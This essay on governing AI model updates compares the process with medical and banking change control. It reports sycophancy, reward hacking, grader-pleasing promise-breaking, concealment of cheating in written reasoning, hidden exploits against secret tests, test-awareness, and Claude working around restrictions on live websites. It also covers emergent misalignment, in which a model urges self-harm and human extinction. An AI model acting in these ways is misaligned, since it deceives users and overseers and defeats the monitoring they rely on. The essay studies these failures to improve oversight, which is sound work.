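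| Check before release | Result |
|---|---|
| Automated tests of ability and behaviour | Generally good |
| Trial with a small number of users | Users seemed to like the new version |
| Hands-on testing by experts | Some felt that the behaviour was slightly off, but nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy |
| A release test for sycophancy | None existed |

OpenAI had to decide whether a few experts' impressions should outweigh good test results. It released the update and later called that the wrong decision.

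The update reached all ChatGPT users on Friday 25 April. By Sunday, staff could see that something was wrong, and late that night they changed the system prompt, the standing instructions included in every conversation. On Monday they began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The episode lasted about five days. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time.

The hospital in the example knows what to measure but has too few patients. OpenAI had plenty of users, but it measured whether they liked its answers, which was the wrong measure because people may like an answer that harms them.

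OpenAI then changed its release rules. Problems such as deception, unreliability or a bad personality can now block a release even if the user trial looks good. The company promised to test for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing, offer an optional early trial of some updates, and announce even subtle changes. It did not publish how often either version gave sycophantic answers, so outsiders can't judge how large the decline was or what level would block a release.

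### The removal and return of GPT-4o

On 7 August 2025, OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Many users objected, some because they had built their work around the old model and others because they missed its tone. Within days, OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying customers.

In OpenAI's own tests, which used prompts designed to provoke flattery, 14.5% of GPT-4o's replies were sycophantic, compared with less than 6% of GPT-5's. The company therefore brought back a model that was more sycophantic than its replacement, even though sycophancy had caused April's rollback. This was defensible as a transition, because people who rely on a model need time to adapt to a new one, but it shows that demand for an old version is not evidence that the old version is safer. OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, after about two weeks' notice, and reported that only 0.1% of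 users were still choosing it on a given day.

### Broad effects of narrow training

The April update's failure is easy to explain in hindsight, since people reward flattery. Other side effects of training are stranger. Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on thousands of examples of code with security holes, in work first reported in 2025 and published in *Nature* in 2026. Fine-tuning means continuing a finished model's training on a smaller set of examples. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) reports that the resulting model told users to electrocute themselves, suggested violence as a way to make money quickly and advocated wiping out humanity, all in answer to questions unrelated to programming. This effect is called emergent misalignment.

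Emergent misalignment is less general than the first reports suggested. The original study's rate of about 20% misaligned answers came from eight questions that the team picked afterwards because they gave interesting results. On 48 questions chosen in advance, the rate was 6%. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) repeated the experiment with 240 prompts on GPT-4o and 12 open models. It compared each model with a copy trained on secure code, because any further training can weaken a model's safety a little. GPT-4o became misaligned again, but only two of the 12 open models did so in both training runs, and both have more than 200 billion parameters. Three more did so in only one run.

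Schreiber and Goldstein saved each model at about eight points during training. Most affected models had learned to write insecure code before the wider misalignment appeared. In five of seven affected runs, stopping early kept at least 90% of what the model had learned about the task without significant misalignment. For GPT-4o, whose intermediate versions they couldn't save, training at a much lower learning rate removed about three-quarters of the misalignment.

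They describe emergent misalignment as avoidable, a stronger claim than their evidence supports. They looked for the latest version with no statistically significant decline in alignment, but their test could have missed a small decline. Under hostile prompts, one of the two large models whose training was stopped early behaved like its copy trained on secure code, but the other behaved like its fully trained, misaligned version. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) tried several learning schedules on one narrow task and found no strong run that was better aligned at a similar training loss.

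Other repairs may hide the fault instead of removing it. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) cites a study of three methods that developers use in production. All three reduced misalignment, but the remaining misalignment appeared only in certain contexts, including some harmless prompts. A model repaired this way could therefore pass a standard test.

These experiments also differ from a developer's ordinary update because their training data were usually bad on purpose. *An Investigation of Model Coherence* (2026) found that narrowly fine-tuned models contradict themselves when asked the same thing repeatedly, and it expresses doubt that findings from them carry over to realistic models. The experiments are therefore not grounds to expect one update in five to produce a dangerous model. Their practical lesson is that tests limited to the subject of an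 update can miss its effects elsewhere.

### A penalty that hid shortcuts

Reinforcement learning can teach a model to get a high score without doing the task, for example by editing the tests that check its code. Developers call this reward hacking. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers can monitor that text for signs of cheating.

In October 2026, Google described a run in which a penalty for hacking, or taking shortcuts, was accidentally applied to the written reasoning as well. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the figures from Google's safety report on its Gemini 4 Argon model. Words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of hacking in the solutions became 26% more frequent. The share of shortcuts that went unmentioned rose from 11.2% at the start to 36.4% by the end. If the number of shortcuts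 rose as much as the signs of them did, the number of unmentioned ones roughly quadrupled. In a comparable run without the mistake, mentions of hacking stayed about constant.

The run was small and wasn't part of any production model, so the figures don't describe Gemini 4 Argon itself. Dragan and Popa (2026) cite the episode in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* as a reason Google doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. For someone choosing between versions, a fall in visible cheating could mean that the model cheats less or that the monitor has stopped working.

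Training a model to stay close to its earlier version can leave bad behavior in place and make its written reasoning misleading. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* used open models to repeat earlier work on reward hacking. The models consistently learned to hack, though this led to wider misalignment only on some tests. When the team added a penalty for moving away from the starting model, the models still hacked, but they wrote reasoning that made them appear to be solving the problem properly.

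### Successive versions from one training run

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, asked whether training makes a model more inclined to please its grader, the automated process that scores its answers. This is hard to observe because, as long as the grader rewards what the developer wants, a model that tries to please the grader behaves the same as one that does what the developer wants.

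The team, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, separated the two by changing what the model believed:

1. They took four intermediate versions of OpenAI's o3 from a run that trained its capabilities, without safety training.
2. They fine-tuned one copy of a version on invented documents, such as memos and news articles, which stated that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty.
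3. They fine-tuned another copy on documents that stated the reverse.
4. They gave both copies a coding task in which the model must promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but needs the tool to finish.

The difference between the copies measures how much the grader's supposed wishes control the model's behaviour. The table shows how often each copy broke the promise.

| What the documents stated | Early version | Late version |
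|---|---|---|
| Grader rewards finishing the task | 40% | 87% |
| Grader rewards honesty | 24% | 9% |
| Difference | 16 points | 78 points |

The gap also widened on a task that tempts the model to falsify reports. Later versions followed the grader more often on harmless matters of coding style across 14 evaluations taken together. Their behavior changed little in conflicts between other authorities, such as users and EU law. The trend was strong on two of the four main coding evaluations and mixed on the other two, and the team doesn't know why.

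These versions lacked safety training, so none of them is the o3 that OpenAI released. The invented documents may also have favoured one side in some unnoticed way. Even so, the result shows that comparing versions by their test scores can mislead. When a model treats a test as rewarding honesty, the late version looks safer than the early one, with 9% broken promises against 24%, so a reviewer with only that test would approve the late version even though it is more dangerous.

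### Continual updates from user feedback

Some companies update language models far more often than OpenAI updated GPT-4o. In September 2025 the makers of Cursor, a coding tool, described how they trained Tab, a model that suggests a programmer's next edit. They released a version, collected data on which suggestions users accepted, trained the model on that data and released it again. Each round took about two hours.

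Their post explains the method with a simple reward: 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for making none. If p is the chance that the user accepts, a suggestion earns on average

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25,

so the model should make a suggestion only when p is above 25%. By the company's count, the new model made 21% fewer suggestions and users accepted them 28% more often.

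Tab suits this method well. It handles hundreds of millions of requests a day, feedback arrives in seconds, and a programmer can undo a bad suggestion. But whether a programmer accepts a suggestion is a poor measure of whether the code is secure, and the problem grows as tasks get longer. In a March 2026 post about Composer, a model that carries out whole coding tasks, the company reported that training had discarded attempts containing an invalid command. The model learned to avoid the penalty for failure by issuing broken commands on tasks it was likely to fail. Engineers noticed and corrected the rule.

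User feedback on personal advice is especially unreliable because the user may never learn that the advice was bad. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes sycophantic models as exploiting quirks in the people who rate them instead of giving better answers. Updating a model rapidly from approval ratings is reasonable where users can check the result quickly, but in other uses it repeats the mistake of April 2025 at shorter intervals.

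### Change plans written in advance

AI developers could commit to tests in advance, as medical device manufacturers do in a predetermined change control plan (PCCP). If OpenAI's rules had blocked any release while expert testers had unresolved doubts, the trial version's popularity with users could not have justified releasing the update. The FDA also asks manufacturers to assess the combined effect of planned changes, and OpenAI thinks the combination of changes in its update caused the problem.

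Testing many behaviours is practical because a developer can generate as many responses as it needs. If a plan contains 200 tests, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, a harmless update will fail about ten of them. Lowering that chance to 0.025% per test keeps the risk of any false alarm across the plan near 5%. The developer would then need about 10,000 responses from each version, ideally to different prompts, for an 80% chance of detecting a rise in sycophantic replies from 10% to 12%. A data centre can produce those in an afternoon, whereas the hospital would wait 20 years for 10,000 patients to deteriorate.

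But 10,000 responses to the other 199 tests don't measure sycophancy if nobody thought to include a test for it. A PCCP also covers only a few planned changes to a device with a narrow purpose, whereas an update to a general-purpose model isn't limited in either way. The commitment to tests and pass marks, with some tests hidden from the developers, transfers to general-purpose models, but the permission to release whatever passes them doesn't.

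### Comparison with earlier versions

Comparing old and new versions on the same inputs is easier for a language model than for a medical one, because the developer doesn't have to wait to see whether patients deteriorate. A developer should compare each new version with the original as well as with the one it replaces, because small losses can add up over several updates. OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o in the year to May 2025.

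Counting negative flips takes some care because language models usually sample their responses at random. If a model answers a question acceptably 90% of the time, comparing the model with itself will show a negative flip in 9% of trials (0.9 × 0.1). The developer therefore has to compare rates of acceptable responses over many responses to each prompt, and Domingues and colleagues generate ten.

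Developers commonly use another language model to judge which responses are acceptable. The measured rate depends on the judge and the cut-off. Domingues and colleagues use two judges from different companies and average the changes each finds. A developer that replaces its judge between updates should rescore the old version of the model with the new judge, or it may mistake a change in the judge for a change in the model.

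A single overall score can hide important differences. Domingues and colleagues tested eight open models on 3,202 items covering eight kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, discrimination and sycophancy. Models with nearly the same overall rate of misalignment could behave badly in different ways. An update might reduce toxic language and increase deception by similar amounts, with little change in the overall score, but most users would not consider that an even trade. Separate limits for each behaviour would prevent such a trade, much as minimum performance levels for each subgroup do for patients. They would not solve the problem that Højmark and colleagues found, in which two versions pass the same test for different reasons.

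### Independent review of material changes

In April 2025, the expert testers noticed more than the automated tests detected, but they lacked the influence that effective challenge requires. People outside the company can add independence. METR, which evaluates frontier models, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release. Højmark and colleagues report that the model hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to learn about a secret set of tests, and that METR recorded the highest rate of cheating it had detected in any public model on its usual set-up.

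Before every material change can be reviewed, someone must decide which changes are material. To judge this, a bank can calculate how much a new model lowers its capital requirement. OpenAI expected the April update to be "fairly subtle" and did not announce it in advance. The US guidance on bank models excludes generative AI, so it provides no definition of a material change for frontier models.

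The EU uses computing power to decide when a company that modifies someone else's general-purpose model becomes responsible for it as a provider. Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, this generally happens only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power that went into the original. Such a threshold is easy to check but is a poor measure of how much the model's behaviour changes. If the insecure-code experiment used 6,000 examples of 500 tokens (word fragments) on a model with 200 billion parameters, it would have taken about 3.6 × 10¹⁸ operations by the usual approximation. The EU presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses systemic risk, and a third of that level is about a million times more than the experiment would have used.

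The original developer has wider duties. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models is voluntary, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed its safety chapter. Signatories must update their risk report if something materially undermines their reasons for considering the risks acceptable, including further training that changes a model's capabilities or tendencies. A developer that makes such a change deliberately must finish the new assessment before release, much as banks review a material change first. However, the code covers systemic risks such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control, so it may not cover an update that makes a chatbot more flattering.

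Developers' own frameworks rely mostly on capability. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework calls for assessing new frontier models, significant changes in how people can use an existing model, and smaller updates that bring an unexpectedly large gain in capability. Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026 and now publishes a report on its models' risks every three to six months. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) has chapters on misuse, loss of control and alignment, including cheating and overreach.

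Neither the GPT-4o update nor emergent misalignment involved a gain in dangerous capability, so a rule based only on such gains would have allowed both. OpenAI later promised to block releases over behaviour, which partly addresses this, but OpenAI itself decides when the promise applies. It would be sensible to give every update a short independent check of behaviour, and to reserve the full review for updates that fail it, add new tools or come from a new training method.

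### Staged release

A developer with hundreds of millions of users can detect very small changes in anything it measures, even if the first stage of a rollout reaches only a small share of them. One per cent of ChatGPT's weekly users in April 2025 was five million people.

Ginzburg (2026), in the Israeli news site Ynet, reports that Google at first limited access to Gemini 4 Argon to security experts and selected partners. This suits a model that can find and repair security holes, because it gives defenders a head start. It is less useful for learning how the model responds to lonely or distressed people, since security experts rarely ask it for emotional support.

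Some harms also build up too slowly for a trial to detect. OpenAI admitted that it had not fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. If an update led one user in 100,000 into a seriously harmful decision, releasing it to 1% of users would affect about 50 people. The company might not learn of any of them, because they might have rated the conversation highly. Reading a sample of conversations, with users' permission, would help more than enlarging the trial.

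Another objection is that a frontier model that can browse the web and run code may cause harm while the developer is still testing it, unlike a hospital's warning model, which can't hurt anyone during a shadow run. For such a frontier model, the first stage begins inside the company, and the developer has to limit what the model can reach before the first test.

### Rollback

OpenAI's rollback of GPT-4o in April 2025 worked because the previous version was recent, OpenAI knew how it behaved, and users lost little by giving up an update meant to improve the model's personality. OpenAI changed the system prompt first, which reduced the harm within hours. Other developers could do the same, changing a model's instructions first and then its weights, which takes longer.

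A model's answers can get worse because of a fault outside its weights. *A postmortem of three recent issues* (Anthropic, 2025) describes a faulty server setting, introduced on 25 August, that made Claude models occasionally insert Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. Anthropic found the problem and reversed the setting on 2 September. Restoring older weights would not have helped. A developer therefore needs a record of the server software, settings and system prompt as well as the model, and must be able to restore each one separately.

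Rolling back to an older model can also be unsafe. Older models are often less capable, and their safeguards predate the latest methods of attack. A company that relies on a model to find vulnerabilities in its software may be less secure after a rollback. Before restoring an old version, the developer should run its current safety tests on that version, including tests written since the version was released.

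Two findings make it harder to choose which version to restore. Højmark and colleagues saw attention to the grader grow over a training run, so the version just before the faulty one may not be clean either. Schreiber and Goldstein cite evidence that misalignment can pass from one model to another that trains on its outputs. If a withdrawn model wrote some of its successor's training data, its influence survives the rollback. Developers therefore need to record which models produced which data.

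### Released weights

Some developers publish their models' weights for anyone to download. After the GPT-4o rollback, Paul Roetzer of the Marketing AI Institute said that if GPT-4o had been an open-source model, "you can't roll these things back." Developers who release weights can publish a corrected version and ask people to use it, but they can't delete the copies people already have.

Those who favour open weights see protection in the fact that no vendor can change a downloaded model overnight or withdraw it, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o in August 2025. A hospital that runs its own copy can keep one version for years, test each new version on its own cases and return to the old one at any time. Open weights also make outside research possible. Schreiber and Goldstein could save intermediate versions of the open models but not of GPT-4o.

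Open weights make it easier for users to roll back a model themselves, but prevent anyone else from doing it for them. This trade-off is good for a modest model whose faults mostly affect the organisation running it, but bad if the fault is an ability to help attackers. The people most likely to keep the dangerous version are those who want to misuse it, and they can also remove safeguards by further training. A developer could offer a new model through its own servers for some months and publish the weights only if no serious fault appears. This would delay the benefits of open weights without losing them, but would not reveal faults that appear only after fine-tuning.

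### Authority to halt

If the hospital switches off its model, it can fall back on its own nurses, whose performance it can measure. A frontier model that drafts letters, writes code and answers medical questions for millions of people has a different fallback for each use, and some users have none that works as well. A complete halt is therefore hard to justify for a moderate fault, and the case for one is strongest when a fault could cause severe and irreversible harm. Institutions that rely on a hosted model still need a fallback, since the vendor may halt it without asking them.

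Partial halts are more practical. A developer can disable one tool, block one kind of request or cut off one group of users. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* reported that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some run by US government agencies, and in most cases had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic judged the impact minimal, but in October 2026 it suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations while keeping the model available to customers.

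That halt contained the known problem with few drawbacks, and it didn't require finding the cause first. One drawback is that tests on an imitation of the web are less realistic, and Højmark and colleagues show examples of models that recognised a test and chose their answer accordingly. Anthropic may therefore learn less about how Claude behaves on real websites while customers continue to use it there. Before restoring access, Anthropic should have limits on what the model can do that don't rely on the model's cooperation.

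Developers have become more cautious about promising to stop in their frameworks. OpenAI's April 2025 framework calls for a halt to further development of a model that reaches its "Critical" level of capability until the company has specified adequate safeguards. In its earlier policy, Anthropic promised to pause training if its safeguards fell behind. It no longer makes that promise unilaterally in the February 2026 version, arguing that if careful developers stop while others continue, the least careful will set the pace. The argument is serious, but every competitor can use it, and Cruise's history shows how strongly the cost of a halt can affect a company's judgement.

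Under the EU's code of practice, a signatory that finds a systemic risk unacceptable must act before going further, if necessary by restricting, withdrawing or recalling the model. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has also been able to order a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model under Article 93 of the AI Act. An order could stop further distribution of published weights, but existing copies would remain in use.

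Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, opposes a general pause but proposed a US law to regulate frontier developers in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). It would require them to assess risks, allow outside testing and accept evaluators inside their offices, and it would let the government block risky training. Developers would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

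A developer could wait before letting a model's work affect its successor, which would give evaluators time to study the model. Otherwise, a hidden fault could spread to the successor through the code and data the model produces. The wait would resemble the two months' notice that European banks give before some model changes. Evaluators inside the company could check that the developer was waiting.

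Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026) that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that large companies want rules they can afford and new competitors can't. This is a fair warning about who writes the details, and applying the rules only above a high level of capability would partly address it. But it leaves open whether developers can be trusted to stop themselves. People who want a general pause will object that 60 to 90 days is too short to find faults that nobody yet knows how to test for.

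The wait applies to a "much stronger" model, but a developer could reach the same strength through a series of modest updates, none of which counts as much stronger than the last. Banks are tempted to do the same with capital models. The remedy in both cases is to compare each new version with the last one that went through the full review.
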